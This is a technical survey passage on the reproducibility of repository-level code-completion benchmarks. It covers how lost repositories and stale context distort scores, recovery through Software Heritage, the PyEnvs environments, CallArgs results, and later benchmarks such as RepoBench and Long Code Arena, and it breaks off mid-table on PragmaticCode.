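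Losing one package can also break others that depend on it. Courtès and colleagues describe a missing source file for one version of OpenJDK, a Java system on which 184 other Guix packages depended. Without another copy of that file, Guix would lose all 185 packages. Similarly, one missing library could remove a completion dataset's items from every project that imports it, even if all those projects were still online.

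### What missing items do to a score

Suppose a test has 1,000 items and a model gets 450 of them right, a score of 45%. Later, 85 items (8.5%, the five-year loss rate for Guix sources) disappear, and the other 915 remain unchanged.

The model's new score can be anywhere from 39.9% to 49.2%, although its answers have not changed. The score is 39.9% (365 of 915) if the model had answered all 85 missing items correctly, and 49.2% (450 of 915) if it had answered them all wrongly.

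More generally, let $s$ be the original score and $m$ the share of items that disappear. Provided the model had at least $m$ of the items right and at least $m$ wrong, the new score $s'$ satisfies

$$\frac{s-m}{1-m} \;\le\; s' \;\le\; \frac{s}{1-m}$$

The extremes are unlikely. If the 85 items disappeared independently and at random, the new score would usually be between 44% and 46%. But a project's items disappear together, and a model may do much better on some projects than on others. If the model had answered 60% of the missing items correctly, its new score would be 43.6%. Abandoned experiments may also be more likely to disappear than well-kept projects. *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering* raises this possibility about its own sample, but nobody can check it because the repositories are gone.

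The uncertainty matters most when a later team compares a new model's score on the remaining items with the old model's published score. A new model that gets 47% on the 915 remaining items may be no better than an old one that got 45% on all 1,000. If the original team publishes its model's answer to every item, anyone can recompute the old score on those 915. The later team can also rerun the old model on them if it is still available.

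This calculation is too favorable to a list of addresses because it assumes that the surviving items have not changed. If the list does not specify commits, many of them will have changed.

### Context that is one commit out of date

An item whose target and context come from different dates is harder to notice than a missing item. Even a short gap between the dates can matter. In the May 2026 study by Weng and colleagues, models copied outdated function signatures that were just one commit older than the new ones.

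The team searched five projects (click, flask, httpx, requests and rich) and found 31 candidates. It kept 19 after manual selection, and 17 after checking that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct could complete the call with the current signature. In 13 of these 17, the two signatures differed by one argument.

The prompt did not indicate whether a signature was current or old. The snippet labels had given hints in a preliminary run, so the team replaced them with neutral ones and repeated the whole experiment. The team scored the answers by matching them against patterns for the old and current calls, without running the code, so a valid call in an unusual form could match neither pattern.

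| Signature in the context | Qwen: correct calls | Qwen: outdated calls | gpt-4.1-mini: correct calls | gpt-4.1-mini: outdated calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 17 of 17 | 0 | 15 of 17 | 0 |
| Old | 0 of 17 | 15 | 1 of 17 | 13 |
| None | 1 of 17 | 0 | 1 of 17 | 0 |

In 22 of the 28 outdated answers, the model left out an argument that the function had since gained. Given the old signature of `chop_cells` in rich, for example, the model passed two arguments where the current version takes three. In five other answers it kept an argument that no longer existed, and in one it rebuilt an old-style version of the function before calling it. The two models mostly failed on the same cases, with 12 in common out of 16. When the context included both signatures, their order did not change the totals.

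Using Qwen to select the cases it was tested on inflates its result somewhat. On the 19 cases before that selection, it wrote 15 outdated calls, or 79% instead of 88%, which is still a very large effect.

A team working from a list of repository addresses could create a similar mismatch by combining published test items with newly downloaded repositories, because the context would be newer than the target, as in the invented `fetchlib` example. Downloading old commits but installing the latest packages could have the same effect. Taking both targets and context from the newest commit avoids the mismatch within each project, but the resulting test differs from the published one.

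### Recovering old versions from Software Heritage

Software Heritage is a public archive that aims to preserve all publicly available source code. By January 2024 it held more than 17 billion distinct source files and 3.5 billion commits from over 250 million projects, according to Courtès and colleagues. Its crawlers visit GitHub and similar sites, and anyone can use its Save Code Now service to request that a particular repository be archived. It stores each repository's development history as well as its latest files, and keeps both even if the owner later deletes the repository or rewrites its history with a force-push. It can therefore help recover missing code, provided that it saved a copy before the change.

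Each archived item has an identifier computed from its contents. For a commit, the current version of this identifier contains the ordinary Git hash after a short prefix:

`swh:1:rev:309cf2674ee7a0749978cf8265ab91a60aea0f7d`

A team that knows a project's commit hash can write this identifier and request the files from the archive, even if the original address is dead. The archive takes minutes to days to prepare a download. An identifier can be correctly written even if the archive doesn't have the commit, so benchmark builders need to check, and submit anything missing, while the repository is still online.

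Software Heritage held 71.7% of the sources that Guix used in May 2019 and 93.8% of those it used in January 2024. Courtès and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the archive's decision, in September 2020, to start collecting sources from a list that Guix publishes. The builders of a benchmark could likewise submit its repositories to the archive on the day of release.

The 2021 dataset is harder to recover because retrieving a version from the archive requires a commit or a date, and the list gives neither. Software Heritage lets users look up a repository's address and see the versions it saved on different visits. A team could take the last version saved before March 2020 for each of the 2,700 repositories and publish the commit hashes. This would not exactly recreate the original data, since the download date is a guess and some projects may have had no visit near it, but later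 teams could all use the same reconstruction.

Packages are also difficult to recover, because Software Heritage unpacks source archives (the compressed files in which developers publish a release) and keeps only their contents. Repacking the contents usually produces a file with slightly different bytes, which an installer that checks hashes will reject. Courtès and colleagues wrote a program, Disarchive, that records how each archive was packed so that it can recreate the original exactly. It could process 97.3% of the 41,521 compressed archives they tried. But some Python packages are on PyPI only in compiled form, which a source-code archive does not cover. For the 2021 dataset, a team would still have to work out which packages the analyser could find in 2020 and which version of PTVS was used.

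## PyEnvs: 2,814 Python projects stored with their dependencies

Pei and colleagues published PyEnvs, a collection of 2,814 Python projects, each stored with the packages it depends on. Because they had already installed the packages, users don't have to. Anyone who rebuilds the 2021 dataset from its list of addresses has to install packages for 2,700 projects, and these may not match the ones the analyser found in 2020. Most of the PyEnvs team worked at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, which also hosts the files.

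### Choosing and installing the projects

The team started with the 5,000 most-downloaded projects on PyPI, according to a public ranking. It wanted to redistribute whole environments, so it kept a project only if the project and all its dependencies had permissive licences. It accepted nine licences: MIT, Apache, BSD, CC0, ZPL 2.1, ISCL, PSF, HPND and the Unlicense.

For each remaining project, the team created a virtual environment and used pip to install the project and its dependencies. pip records each package it installs, and the team used these records to locate the source code. This produced environments for 2,814 of the original 5,000 projects (56%). Most of the others were presumably dropped because of their licences, though some may have failed to install.

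This licence rule is stricter than the one for Py150, which applied only to the project that a file came from. The PyEnvs rule excludes an MIT-licensed project if even one of its dependencies has a licence outside the permitted nine. Applied strictly, it would exclude requests, the usual Python library for fetching web pages, and every project that uses it. The library itself has an Apache licence, but it installs certifi, a set of security certificates under the Mozilla Public License, which is not one of the nine.

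The risk of exclusion grows with the number of dependencies. Suppose that 95% of packages have an acceptable licence. A project with no dependencies then has a 95% chance of being included. If the licences are independent, a project with ten dependencies has a chance of 0.95¹¹, or about 57%, because all eleven packages must pass. The filter therefore favours projects with few dependencies, even though the collection's main purpose is to supply dependencies.

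PyEnvs also contains less of each project than a copy of its repository would, because pip installs what the developers published on PyPI, and they often leave out tests, examples and maintenance scripts. It installs optional dependencies only if somebody asks for them, so PyEnvs may, for example, contain the code for a plotting feature but not the plotting library it needs.

### Finding a definition with the language server

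Pei and colleagues analysed the projects with Jedi Language Server, which lets editors query the Python analysis library Jedi. They gave the server a separate workspace (the folder a programmer has open in an editor) for each project, based on that project's virtual environment. The server therefore had the same files as it would for a developer working on that project.

Separate workspaces also keep library versions apart. For example, if two environments contain different versions of a hypothetical library called `fetchlib`, a query about `fetch` in either project returns the definition from that project's version.

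The exchange about `torch.zeros(5)` that Pei and colleagues print has only a few parts:

| | Request | Response |
|---|---|---|
| File | the two-line program | `torch/_C/_VariableFunctions.pyi` |
| Line | 1 | 1547 |
| Character | 12 | 4 to 9 |

The protocol counts from zero, so line 1 is the second line of the program. If that line reads `x = torch.zeros(5)`, character 12 is the `r` in `zeros`, and any other letter of the name would also work. The response points to the 1,548th line of a file in the installed copy of PyTorch. In a line that begins `def zeros(`, the name starts at character 4 and ends just before character 9.

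A `.pyi` file is a stub, which lists functions with their parameters and types but omits their code. PyTorch needs one because much of it is compiled code that a Python analyser cannot read. The server can show a model how to call `torch.zeros`, but not how the function works. For a function written in ordinary Python, the same query would lead to the full code.

Since the server returns only a definition's location, the team had to open the file and read the definition. To build CallArgs, its test of filling in function arguments, the team parsed every project file into a syntax tree, found the function calls and queried the server for each definition. Calls with the same definition must refer to the same function, so the team grouped them to collect examples of how the project uses it. Searching by name alone would be less reliable, because two unrelated classes can both have a method called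 `get`.

### What the stored copies fix

| Component | Does the release fix it? |
|---|---|
| Project code | Yes, as stored files |
| Dependencies | Yes, in the versions pip chose at the time |
| Python | Partly: the paper names version 3.9.12, but a virtual environment usually relies on a Python installation outside its own folder |
| Jedi and Jedi Language Server | No, the paper gives no version of Jedi |
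| System libraries | No |
| Operating system and processor type | No, the paper names neither |

Storing the packages solves the problem in the `fetchlib` example, but it takes up far more space than a list of exact versions, since many environments contain the same packages. A container image would also have preserved Python and the system libraries.

On Linux, `venv`, Python's standard tool for creating virtual environments, normally links to an existing interpreter, though it has an option to copy the interpreter instead. The standard library stays outside the environment either way, so anyone who downloads PyEnvs needs a suitable Python installation before a language server can find the definition of `os.path.join`.

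Virtual environments also contain absolute file paths, which break when the folder moves. The usual advice is to recreate the environment at its new location, which means reinstalling every package. But a language server mostly needs to read the package files, and moving the folder doesn't change them. The stored environments should therefore work much better for analysis than for running the projects.

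The missing Jedi version matters only for new queries. CallArgs already includes the definition, implementation and usage information for each call, according to *PyEnvs and CallArgs*, Amazon's download page for both datasets, so a team can repeat the completion test without starting a server. To extract new items from PyEnvs, a team must choose a Jedi version, and Jedi has changed since the paper. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded an update to Jedi's repository in May 2026.

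Compiled packages tie an environment to one kind of computer. *No Snake Oil* (2026), a study of Python package builds, examined recent releases of 2,447 PyPI packages and found compiled components in 317 (13%). The share of PyEnvs environments affected could well be higher, because one compiled library affects every environment that contains it.

System libraries are a related problem, because pip does not manage them. *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (2026) describes a benchmark of 200 Python repositories, 54 of which contain more than 10% non-Python code. This code typically has to be compiled or otherwise prepared before the project's tests can start. Larger repositories also rely more on system libraries. These gaps would matter a great deal to a benchmark that ran the projects, but CallArgs only compares text.

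A later team could probably recover some of the missing details from the stored files. The metadata of an installed package normally includes its version and, if it is compiled, the platform it was built for. A virtual environment also has a configuration file with its Python version. The language server is harder to identify, because it did not have to be installed in the environments it analysed. But Python 3.9.12 came out in March 2022 and the team presented its paper in early 2023, so the server was probably a version from about that time. A later team could test the candidates to see which one reproduces the definitions stored in CallArgs.

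### Four levels of isolation

Separating training projects from test projects is not enough when the model also receives code from their dependencies. Popular packages depend on one another, so a test project can reappear as a dependency of a training project.

Pei and colleagues therefore keep the two sides apart in both roles. If a package is a training project or a dependency of one, it may not be a test project or a dependency of one. Let $T$ be the set of training projects, $E$ the set of test projects, and $D(S)$ the third-party packages that the projects in a set $S$ depend on directly. The rule is then

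$$(T \cup D(T)) \cap (E \cup D(E)) = \varnothing$$

This expands into four conditions. Adding them one at a time gives four levels of isolation, each of which includes the levels above it in the table:

| Level | Added condition | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $T \cap E = \varnothing$ | A project in both training and test |
| 2 | $D(T) \cap E = \varnothing$ | A test project that a training project depends on |
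| 3 | $T \cap D(E) = \varnothing$ | A training project that a test project depends on |
| 4 | $D(T) \cap D(E) = \varnothing$ | A library that projects on both sides depend on |

The rule exempts Python's standard library. Pei and colleagues treat modules such as `os` and `pickle` as public knowledge. Without this exemption, hardly any two projects could pass level 4.

Suppose the only training project is an invented program called `tidechart`, which uses requests and click, and the only test project is `bookfinder`, which uses requests and rich. The sets are

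$$T = \{\text{tidechart}\}, \quad D(T) = \{\text{requests}, \text{click}\}$$

$$E = \{\text{bookfinder}\}, \quad D(E) = \{\text{requests}, \text{rich}\}$$

The projects are different and neither depends on the other, so $T \cap E$, $D(T) \cap E$ and $T \cap D(E)$ are all empty. The split passes level 3 but fails level 4 because $D(T) \cap D(E)$ contains the `requests` package.

The shared library can give the model an advantage. If `tidechart` contains the call `requests.get(url, timeout=30)`, the model trains on that call along with the definition of `requests.get`. When `bookfinder` makes a similar call, the model may fill in the arguments from what it learned about `requests`, even though it was not trained on `bookfinder`.

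Level 4 rules out a lot of training data. If even one test project uses requests, the training set must exclude requests itself and every other project that uses it. Pei and colleagues drew the validation and test projects at random, then selected training projects that met the isolation requirement. After trying different sample sizes, they chose a split of roughly 10:1:1, with 1,578 training, 145 validation and 145 test projects, or 1,868 in total. The other 946 projects, about a third of PyEnvs, are not in CallArgs but remain available for other tasks.

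A rough calculation shows why so many dropped out. Suppose 100 of the 2,814 projects use a certain library. If a team draws 145 test projects at random, the chance that none of them uses the library is about

$$\left(1 - \frac{145}{2814}\right)^{100} \approx 0.005$$

So in about 199 of 200 draws, the training set loses every project that uses the library. A larger test set would also include less common libraries, which would shrink the training set further.

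The remaining training projects probably have few third-party dependencies, or unusual ones. This makes the test harder than everyday completion, since a model that helps a programmer with the `requests` library has normally seen plenty of code that uses it. Level 4 is suited to testing whether a model can use an unfamiliar library when given the definition. Level 1 is closer to ordinary use on a new project, and the *WILDS* split of Py150 by repository satisfies it.

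The isolation applies only to the training that Pei and colleagues did themselves. They started with models such as CodeGPT and CodeGen, which had already been trained on public Python code. Many of the most-downloaded packages have been on GitHub for years, so the models had probably already seen some of the test projects and many of their dependencies, however PyEnvs was divided.

ReccEval, a completion benchmark introduced in *Dataflow-Guided Retrieval Augmentation for Repository-Level Code Completion* (2024), deals with this problem by using newer code. It also uses permissively licensed projects from PyPI, but only those first released between 1 January and 28 April 2023, after the training collections of concern were released. This protection lasts only until someone trains a model on more recent code. ReccEval includes at most ten items from each project.

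### Popular packages, frozen in time

Ranking projects by downloads favours libraries that other libraries rely on over finished applications, because installing a package with pip also downloads its dependencies, and those downloads count too. Developers of such libraries write for strangers, so their functions are likely to have clearer names and better documentation than those in a company's internal code. Results on PyEnvs may not carry over to that internal code.

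Weng and colleagues give a similar warning about their study of outdated signatures, which used five mature public libraries. They do not treat their results as an estimate for all repositories, and they say the risks may differ in private codebases, fast-changing products and projects with weaker tests.

PyEnvs is also ageing, so its scores are becoming a poorer guide to how well a model completes code written today. Amazon plans no updates, and Python 3.9 stopped receiving security fixes in October 2025. A model trained on more recent code may predict an argument that a library added in 2024, and would be marked wrong if the stored target predates it. The old definition in the context should reduce such mistakes, but it won't help a model that receives only the text around the call.

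Pei and colleagues published the scripts that generated PyEnvs and CallArgs, so another team could build a newer collection. Running those scripts in 2026 would not recreate the original, because the download ranking has changed and pip would choose newer versions of many packages.

### Availability and later use

PyEnvs was released too late for Agrawal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) to use in *Guiding Language Models of Code with Global Context using Monitors*. They wanted real projects complete with build environments and dependencies, and PyEnvs was one of only two datasets they identified that included these. Neither was publicly available when they wrote, so they built their own collection of 100 Java projects.

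No later paper appears to report results on PyEnvs or CallArgs. The GitHub repository with the scripts had eight stars, no forks and no reported issues in an index record from more than two years after its last update. The low use may be partly due to the late release and to the work of using thousands of Python environments when other benchmarks supply their context as plain text. It is a practical weakness because there are few published scores to compare with a new result on CallArgs.

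Still, Pei and colleagues released both their data and their code, which most similar papers don't. *Towards an Understanding of Context Utilization in Code Intelligence* (2025) reviewed 146 papers on giving code models additional context and found that only 57 had released data and 65 had released code.

Amazon's download page still listed both datasets in August 2026, and anyone can access them without an AWS account. The page recommends a citation with the date of access but gives no version number or checksum, so a team that uses the files should record their hashes to let others confirm later that they have the same copy.

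A listing doesn't guarantee that the files will stay online. The AWS Open Data Sponsorship Program pays for the storage, but its terms let AWS change or end the program at any time. Participation also ends automatically after two years, so Amazon has presumably renewed it for PyEnvs or will have to. A user on AWS re:Post, the company's question-and-answer site, reported that the storage area for another open dataset, `amazon-bodym`, no longer existed.

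PyEnvs includes only projects and dependencies with permissive licences, so a university or public archive can host a second copy without asking thousands of developers for permission. The host would have to keep each package's licence and copyright notices, because Amazon provides no single licence for the whole collection.

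## CallArgs: what project and dependency code adds to completion accuracy

Pei and colleagues used CallArgs to measure how much better a model fills in a function's arguments when it is given the function's code and other calls to it. With this context, the model CodeT5-base got 63% of argument lists exactly right, up from 47%. Most of the gain came from calls to the project's own functions, and very little came from calls to its dependencies.

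### Predicting a whole argument list

The answer can include positional arguments such as `address` and keyword arguments such as `timeout=30`. Let $a_1, \dots, a_k$ be its tokens, $B$ the code before them in the function that contains the call, and $F$ the code that follows them there. In the left-to-right form, the model sees only $B$:

$$P(a_1, \dots, a_k \mid B) = \prod_{t=1}^{k} P(a_t \mid B, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

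In the fill-in form, it also sees $F$:

$$P(a_1, \dots, a_k \mid B, F) = \prod_{t=1}^{k} P(a_t \mid B, F, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. If a model gives the five tokens of `address, timeout=30` probabilities of 0.6, 0.9, 0.5, 1 and 0.8, the whole list has a probability of only 0.22.

This "local context" is limited to the enclosing function. A code editor would normally have the rest of the file too, so scores with local context alone understate what an ordinary file-level tool could do.

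The test set has 49,085 calls from 1,701 files in 145 projects, kept separate from the training projects and their dependencies. Another 364,752 calls are for training and 42,841 for validation. The test set averages about 340 calls per project, but the selection rules don't cap the number from each project, so a few large projects could strongly influence the score.

Pei and colleagues left out calls with no arguments, which they thought might be too easy, and calls outside any function. They also dropped error messages, logging, type conversions such as `int`, unit-test assertions and a few special functions such as `sleep`. Finally, they excluded calls whose arguments contain a string literal and calls whose definition the language server could not find.

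The string rule removes a lot of everyday code. For example, it would exclude `os.path.join(folder, "page.html")` and `open(path, "w")`, two of the four calls in the short invented file from the discussion of Py150. The call to `fetch` could stay, but only if `fetchlib` is installed.

### Implementations and uses

The first kind of added context is the function's implementation, meaning its full definition in Python. The second is a selection of other places where the project calls the same function. Pei and colleagues illustrate both with an item from Robot Framework, a tool for automated testing. The call is inside a method named `_set_arguments`, which has the parameters `self`, `arguments` and `context`. The method splits `arguments` into `positional` and `named`, stores the context's variables as `variables`, and then reaches the gap:

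```python
args, kwargs = self.arguments.map(
```

The language server leads to the implementation of `map`, which starts with this line:

```python
def map(self, positional, named, replace_defaults=True):
```

The rest of it passes the three values on to a helper object.

Another method in the project uses the function like this:

```python
positional, named = self.arguments.map(positional, named)
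```

The obvious guess, `positional, named`, is wrong. Robot Framework's *Source code for robot.running.userkeywordrunner* calls the same method with `positional, named, replace_defaults=False`. A model that copied the other use would get an EM of 0 and an edit similarity of 0.41.

The implementation shows that a third parameter exists and defaults to `True`, but not why this call needs `False`. The best clue is in `_set_variables`, a method further down the same file, which fills in default values itself. Neither form of the task shows the model that method.

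A model has access to uses from earlier in the same file and from any other file in the project. Some of those files may be newer than the line being completed, so the left-to-right form does not quite match the conditions of writing new code.

Popular functions can have hundreds of uses, so the team ranked them by overlap with the target:

$$\text{overlap}(u) = \frac{|S_l \cap S_u|}{|S_l|}$$

Here $S_l$ is the set of tokens before the target's arguments, and $S_u$ is the set of tokens before the arguments in use $u$. In the Robot Framework example, if we count only names for simplicity, the target has ten: `_set_arguments`, `self`, `arguments`, `context`, `positional`, `named`, `variables`, `args`, `kwargs` and `map`. Six of them also come before the arguments in the other use, so the overlap is 0.6. The denominator is the same for every candidate, so the ranking depends only on the number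 of shared tokens, which favors uses in long functions.

If the combined input is too long, the team cuts the end of the implementation and the beginning of each use. This keeps the function's signature and the code closest to each call.

### Adding context without training for it

The first experiment used four models that generate code from left to right. Pei and colleagues trained each one on next-token prediction over the CallArgs training files, so that unfamiliar data would not put any of them at a disadvantage. They then had the models generate argument lists with and without the extra context. The models had not been trained on inputs arranged in this way.

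| Model | Accuracy on single tokens | EM with local context | EM with implementation | EM with uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGPT | 72.18 | 36.29 | 37.40 | 44.99 |
| CodeGPT-adapted | 72.59 | 37.24 | 38.25 | 46.58 |
| UnixCoder | 75.88 | 38.45 | 40.04 | 47.93 |
| CodeGen | 78.73 | 43.45 | 46.26 | 52.99 |

With local context, the models got 72–79% of single tokens right but only 36–43% of argument lists. Pei and colleagues conclude that arguments are harder to predict than average code. They may be, but the two measures aren't directly comparable, because one wrong token makes a whole list wrong. A model that gets each token right 72% of the time, independently, would get about 37% of three-token lists right even if arguments were no harder than other code.

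Adding uses of the called function to the prompt raised EM by 9.27 points on average, while adding its implementation raised it by 1.63. One plausible reason is that a use often contains the answer, or something close to it, in the project's own variable names. An implementation has the function's own parameter names, so the model still has to work out which of the caller's variables to pass for each one.

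### Training on both kinds of context

Pei and colleagues next trained models specifically to predict arguments, with implementations and uses in the input. CodeT5-base's score rose from 47.16 to 62.73 in the left-to-right form and from 56.59 to 69.28 in the fill-in form. The left-to-right comparison also doubled the maximum input from 512 to 1,024 tokens, but this explains little of the gain, because the score still reached 61.59 with inputs of equal length.

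They also separated the results by where the function came from. These are CodeT5-base's left-to-right scores:

| Origin of the function | EM, local context | EM, both kinds added | Gain | Share of test calls | Contribution to the overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard library | 52.38 | 60.12 | 7.74 | 39% | 3.0 |
| Same project | 45.02 | 66.53 | 21.51 | 53% | 11.3 |
| Third-party package | 35.77 | 50.86 | 15.09 | 8% | 1.2 |

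The last two columns follow from the scores. Each overall score is an average of the three rows, weighted by the shares $w_s$, $w_p$ and $w_t$ of standard-library, project and third-party calls:

$$w_s + w_p + w_t = 1$$

$$52.38\,w_s + 45.02\,w_p + 35.77\,w_t = 47.16$$

$$60.12\,w_s + 66.53\,w_p + 50.86\,w_t = 62.73$$

The only solution is roughly 0.39, 0.53 and 0.08. The fill-in scores, which are separate results, fit the same weights almost perfectly.

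Third-party calls are therefore about 4,000 of the 49,085. They gained 15 points, but they are so few that this adds only about one point to the overall score. The licence rule for PyEnvs probably helps keep their number low, since it favours projects with few dependencies. Dependency code should matter more in an ordinary web application, which calls third-party packages far more often.

Measuring the 15-point gain requires the installed packages. A language server can find a project's own functions in the project's files, and standard-library functions in any suitable Python installation. If a package is missing, the server can't find its functions, so there is no implementation to add, and the selection rules exclude the call from the test.

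Readers could not tell from the overall score that third-party calls were missing. If all of them disappeared, CodeT5-base's score would rise from 62.7 to 63.8, because it scores lowest on those calls.

Some of the third-party gain might be available without installing any packages. A text search for a function's name would find many of its uses in the project, though it might confuse functions that share a name. The breakdown by origin combines implementations and uses, so it doesn't show how much of the gain depends on the package's own code.

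### Are the models just copying?

Pei and colleagues tested whether copying the arguments of similar calls makes the task trivial and concluded that it does not, even though seeing other calls to the function helps so much. For example, copying fails on the Robot Framework item.

Copying probably accounts for some of the gain. On the validation set, Pei and colleagues counted how often at least one of the top-ranked uses had exactly the same arguments as the target. The share grew little beyond the first six uses, which they think partly explains why giving a model more uses did not necessarily improve its score.

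Programmers who call the same function twice often want the same arguments, so an editor that suggests them is useful. However, the score depends on the project's other files staying the same, because an edit to one of them could remove the call that contained the answer.

### How much could a changed package alter the score?

Pei and colleagues did not rerun CallArgs with different dependency versions. Their results show that context affects accuracy, but not how much rebuilding the environments with newer packages would change a score.

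The shares above allow a rough estimate of how far CodeT5-base's overall score could drop. It would drop by about 1.2 points if the added context became useless for every third-party call and accuracy on those calls fell back to 35.77. Weng and colleagues found that outdated context can also mislead a model. In the worst case, the model would get every third-party call wrong, and its overall score would drop by about 4 points.

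Both figures assume that the items stay the same and that only third-party calls are affected. A new package version could also prevent the server from tracing some of the project's own functions, for example when a class in the project builds on a class from the package. But most functions don't change between two versions, so the real effect on CallArgs could easily be below one point. A benchmark with a larger share of third-party calls would be more sensitive to version changes.

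### Project context and newer models

The models in these experiments date from 2020 to 2022 and are far weaker than current ones. Studies from 2025 and 2026 still find large gains from project context, although they use different tasks and their numbers are not directly comparable with those from CallArgs.

*PolyCodeEval* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had models write 2,324 missing functions in 58 real projects, then ran the projects' tests on the results. Given a description of the function and its interface, GPT-5.4 wrote 48.8% of the functions correctly. This rose to 71.7% with RepoCoder, which searches the project for relevant code, then uses the model's first draft to search again. More elaborate ways of choosing context had no consistent advantage. The prompt behind the 48.8% result left out even the rest of the function's own file, so the 23-point gain can't all be attributed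 to code from other files.

Small models show gains of a similar size when completing single lines. Sapronov and Glukhov (2025), in *On Pretraining for Project-Level Code Completion*, tested models on lines that use something defined elsewhere in the project. Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters completed 27.2% of these lines correctly from the current file alone and 48.5% with project code added. A version with a third as many parameters reached 44.2% with project code, well above the larger model's score without it.

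The second condition also allowed inputs of 16,000 tokens instead of 4,000. Scores on lines that use definitions from the current file rose too, from 34.3% to 49.7%, so definitions in other files don't explain all of the gain. OpenCoder, which was built for about 4,000 tokens, couldn't handle the longer input, and its score fell from 26.4% to zero.

Added context can also turn correct completions into wrong ones. Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios*, counted the gains and losses on 3,000 Python lines. With code from other files, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B completed 882 lines correctly, up from 771. It got 237 new lines right but 126 others wrong, about one in six of those it had completed correctly without the added code. A third of the test lines did not involve other files, so the extra code could often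 distract the model.

After Dai and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B to use both sources of context, the number of spoiled answers fell from 130 to 41.

The advantage of uses over implementations has a parallel in newer work with agents, which are models that explore a project by running commands. In *ReCUBE*, Hong, Ascoli and Choi (2026) removed the function bodies and imports from one file of a project and asked models to rebuild it. Even with all the project's other relevant files in the prompt, GPT-5 passed every test for only 37.57% of the files. An agent running GPT-5 Mini did so for 31.22%, and for 38.78% once it had tools that pointed it to the code calling the missing functions. These tools also supplied class hierarchies, similar files and a syntax check, so callers don't explain the whole improvement. Agents that looked at more of the callers did better on files of medium-to-high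 difficulty, but across all files there was almost no relationship.

The most helpful context varies from item to item. In *CARET*, a small model completed lines with two selections of project code, and each selection solved items that the other missed. Picking the better selection for each item would have raised EM by up to 6 points over using the better single selection throughout. In the same study, sampling ten answers without any project code and choosing the one that best fitted the code after the gap raised EM from 27.62 to 32.25 on one test.

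The best context may come from a project's change history rather than its current files. In *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of code completion in the programming language Pharo, signatures from the surrounding class and package improved most of the stronger models. Showing them the most recently modified methods raised two measures of text similarity by 14.54% and 20.21%. To repeat that test, a team needs a record of the order in which programmers made their changes, which a plain copy of the files lacks.

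Nearly all this recent evidence concerns a project's own code. Hong and colleagues give models the version and a short description of each package, but not its source. LibEvoBench is the closest current counterpart to the third-party results in CallArgs. The right documentation added 10 to 20 points in LibEvoBench, compared with the 15-point gain on third-party calls in CallArgs, so newer models do not seem to have memorised enough about libraries to do without documentation.

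## Repository-level completion benchmarks since 2023: stored text or runnable projects

Pei and colleagues had to install packages to build CallArgs, but scoring an answer on it only requires comparing two strings. Later benchmarks differ in whether scoring requires a working installation. RepoBench and Long Code Arena store text and compare strings. PragmaticCode, RepoExec and REPOCOD compile the completed project or run tests on it, so they can accept a correct answer that differs from the original.

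### RepoBench: the next line and the code it imports

*RepoBench* (Liu, Xu and McAuley, 2024) tests whether a model can predict the next line of a Python or Java file. Its test items come from 1,075 Python and 594 Java repositories created on GitHub between 9 February and 3 August 2023. The team used a parser to find each name that a file imports from elsewhere in the project, the code that defines it, and the lines that use it. Items that hide the first such line in a file are the hardest, because the model has no earlier use to copy. Other items hide a later use, or a line that uses nothing from other files.

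A parser needs only the source text, so the team did not have to install any packages. The drawback is that the added context comes only from the project, not from its dependencies.

In one experiment, the team measured how much each part of the input helps Codex, the OpenAI model behind early versions of GitHub Copilot. On first uses in Python, Codex got 7.3% of lines exactly right when given up to 30 preceding lines. Adding the file's import statements raised this to 22.3%, and adding the imported code raised it to 28.4%. Most of the improvement came from text at the top of the same file, which a file-level dataset like Py150 also includes.

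Codex has been unavailable since January 2024, so nobody outside OpenAI can reproduce this experiment or any of the published results on RepoBench's end-to-end task. In that task, a system first searches for relevant code and then completes the line.

The first release of RepoBench stored the finished input and the correct next line, according to its Hugging Face data card. The card for the more detailed *RepoBench v1.1* lists the whole target file, the imported snippets and a creation date for each of 23,561 items. Neither card has a field for the commit.

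A team can rerun RepoBench's standard test without the commit, but it can't reliably recover the rest of the project, which includes some of the most useful context. CallArgs showed that other calls to a function help a model more than the function's own code, and RepoBench stores the imported code but not the calls to it in other files.

### Long Code Arena: the project just before a file was added

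Bogomolov, Eliseeva and colleagues (2024), in *Long Code Arena*, store far more of each project. They started with 4,343 repositories, each with a permissive licence, at least 1,000 commits and at least ten contributors. They searched the Git histories for commits after 1 January 2022 that added Python files of 200 to 2,000 lines. The model has to complete selected lines of such a file, given the project as it stood at the previous commit.

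Using the previous commit prevents a leak that affects most other repository-level benchmarks. Suppose a file defines the function `parse_date`, and somebody later adds a second file that calls `parse_date(text, strict=True)`. If a benchmark takes both files from the newest version of the project, the second file reveals that the function has a parameter named `strict`, even though that call did not exist when the programmer wrote the function.

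The completion test has 934 files and about 32,800 lines to complete, with at most five files per repository in each of four size groups. Bogomolov and colleagues label the lines by whether the functions they use come from the rest of the project, the same file, or other files in the same commit. Lines in the last category are especially hard because the stored project predates the commit and doesn't contain those functions.

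Exact match ignores only spaces at the beginning and end of a line. On projects in the second-smallest group, CodeLlama-7B completed 53% more of the lines that use project functions when it received code from nearby files. On lines that use functions from the same file, the gain was 16%.

Each row of the *Long Code Arena* dataset on Hugging Face holds a commit hash, the target file and the text of the project's other files. In one row, from a machine-learning project called FedML, the snapshot has five files: a licence, a README and three configuration files, so the context contains no code. In the smallest size group, snapshots have between 0 and 52 Python files, with a median of 4, so some of these "project-level" items are file-level ones.

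Since the snapshots include build files, a team could install a project's packages and run a language server on it. The team would have to choose package versions itself wherever the project gives only a range.

A test that has to run is much harder to preserve, as another task in the same collection shows. The model must repair a project whose automated checks fail on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running such checks. The team could collect only failures from the previous 90 days because older logs were unavailable. It then reran every case and dropped those where the broken version no longer failed or the repaired version no longer passed. The final set has 77 tasks. Scoring an answer requires uploading it to GitHub and running the checks there.

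### PragmaticCode: Java projects that compile

PyEnvs was not yet available when Agrawal and colleagues needed complete projects, so they built PragmaticCode. They started with the 1,000 most-starred Java repositories created after 31 March 2022 and ended up with a tenth of them:

| Stage | Projects left |
|---|---|
| On the list from GitHub | 1,000 |
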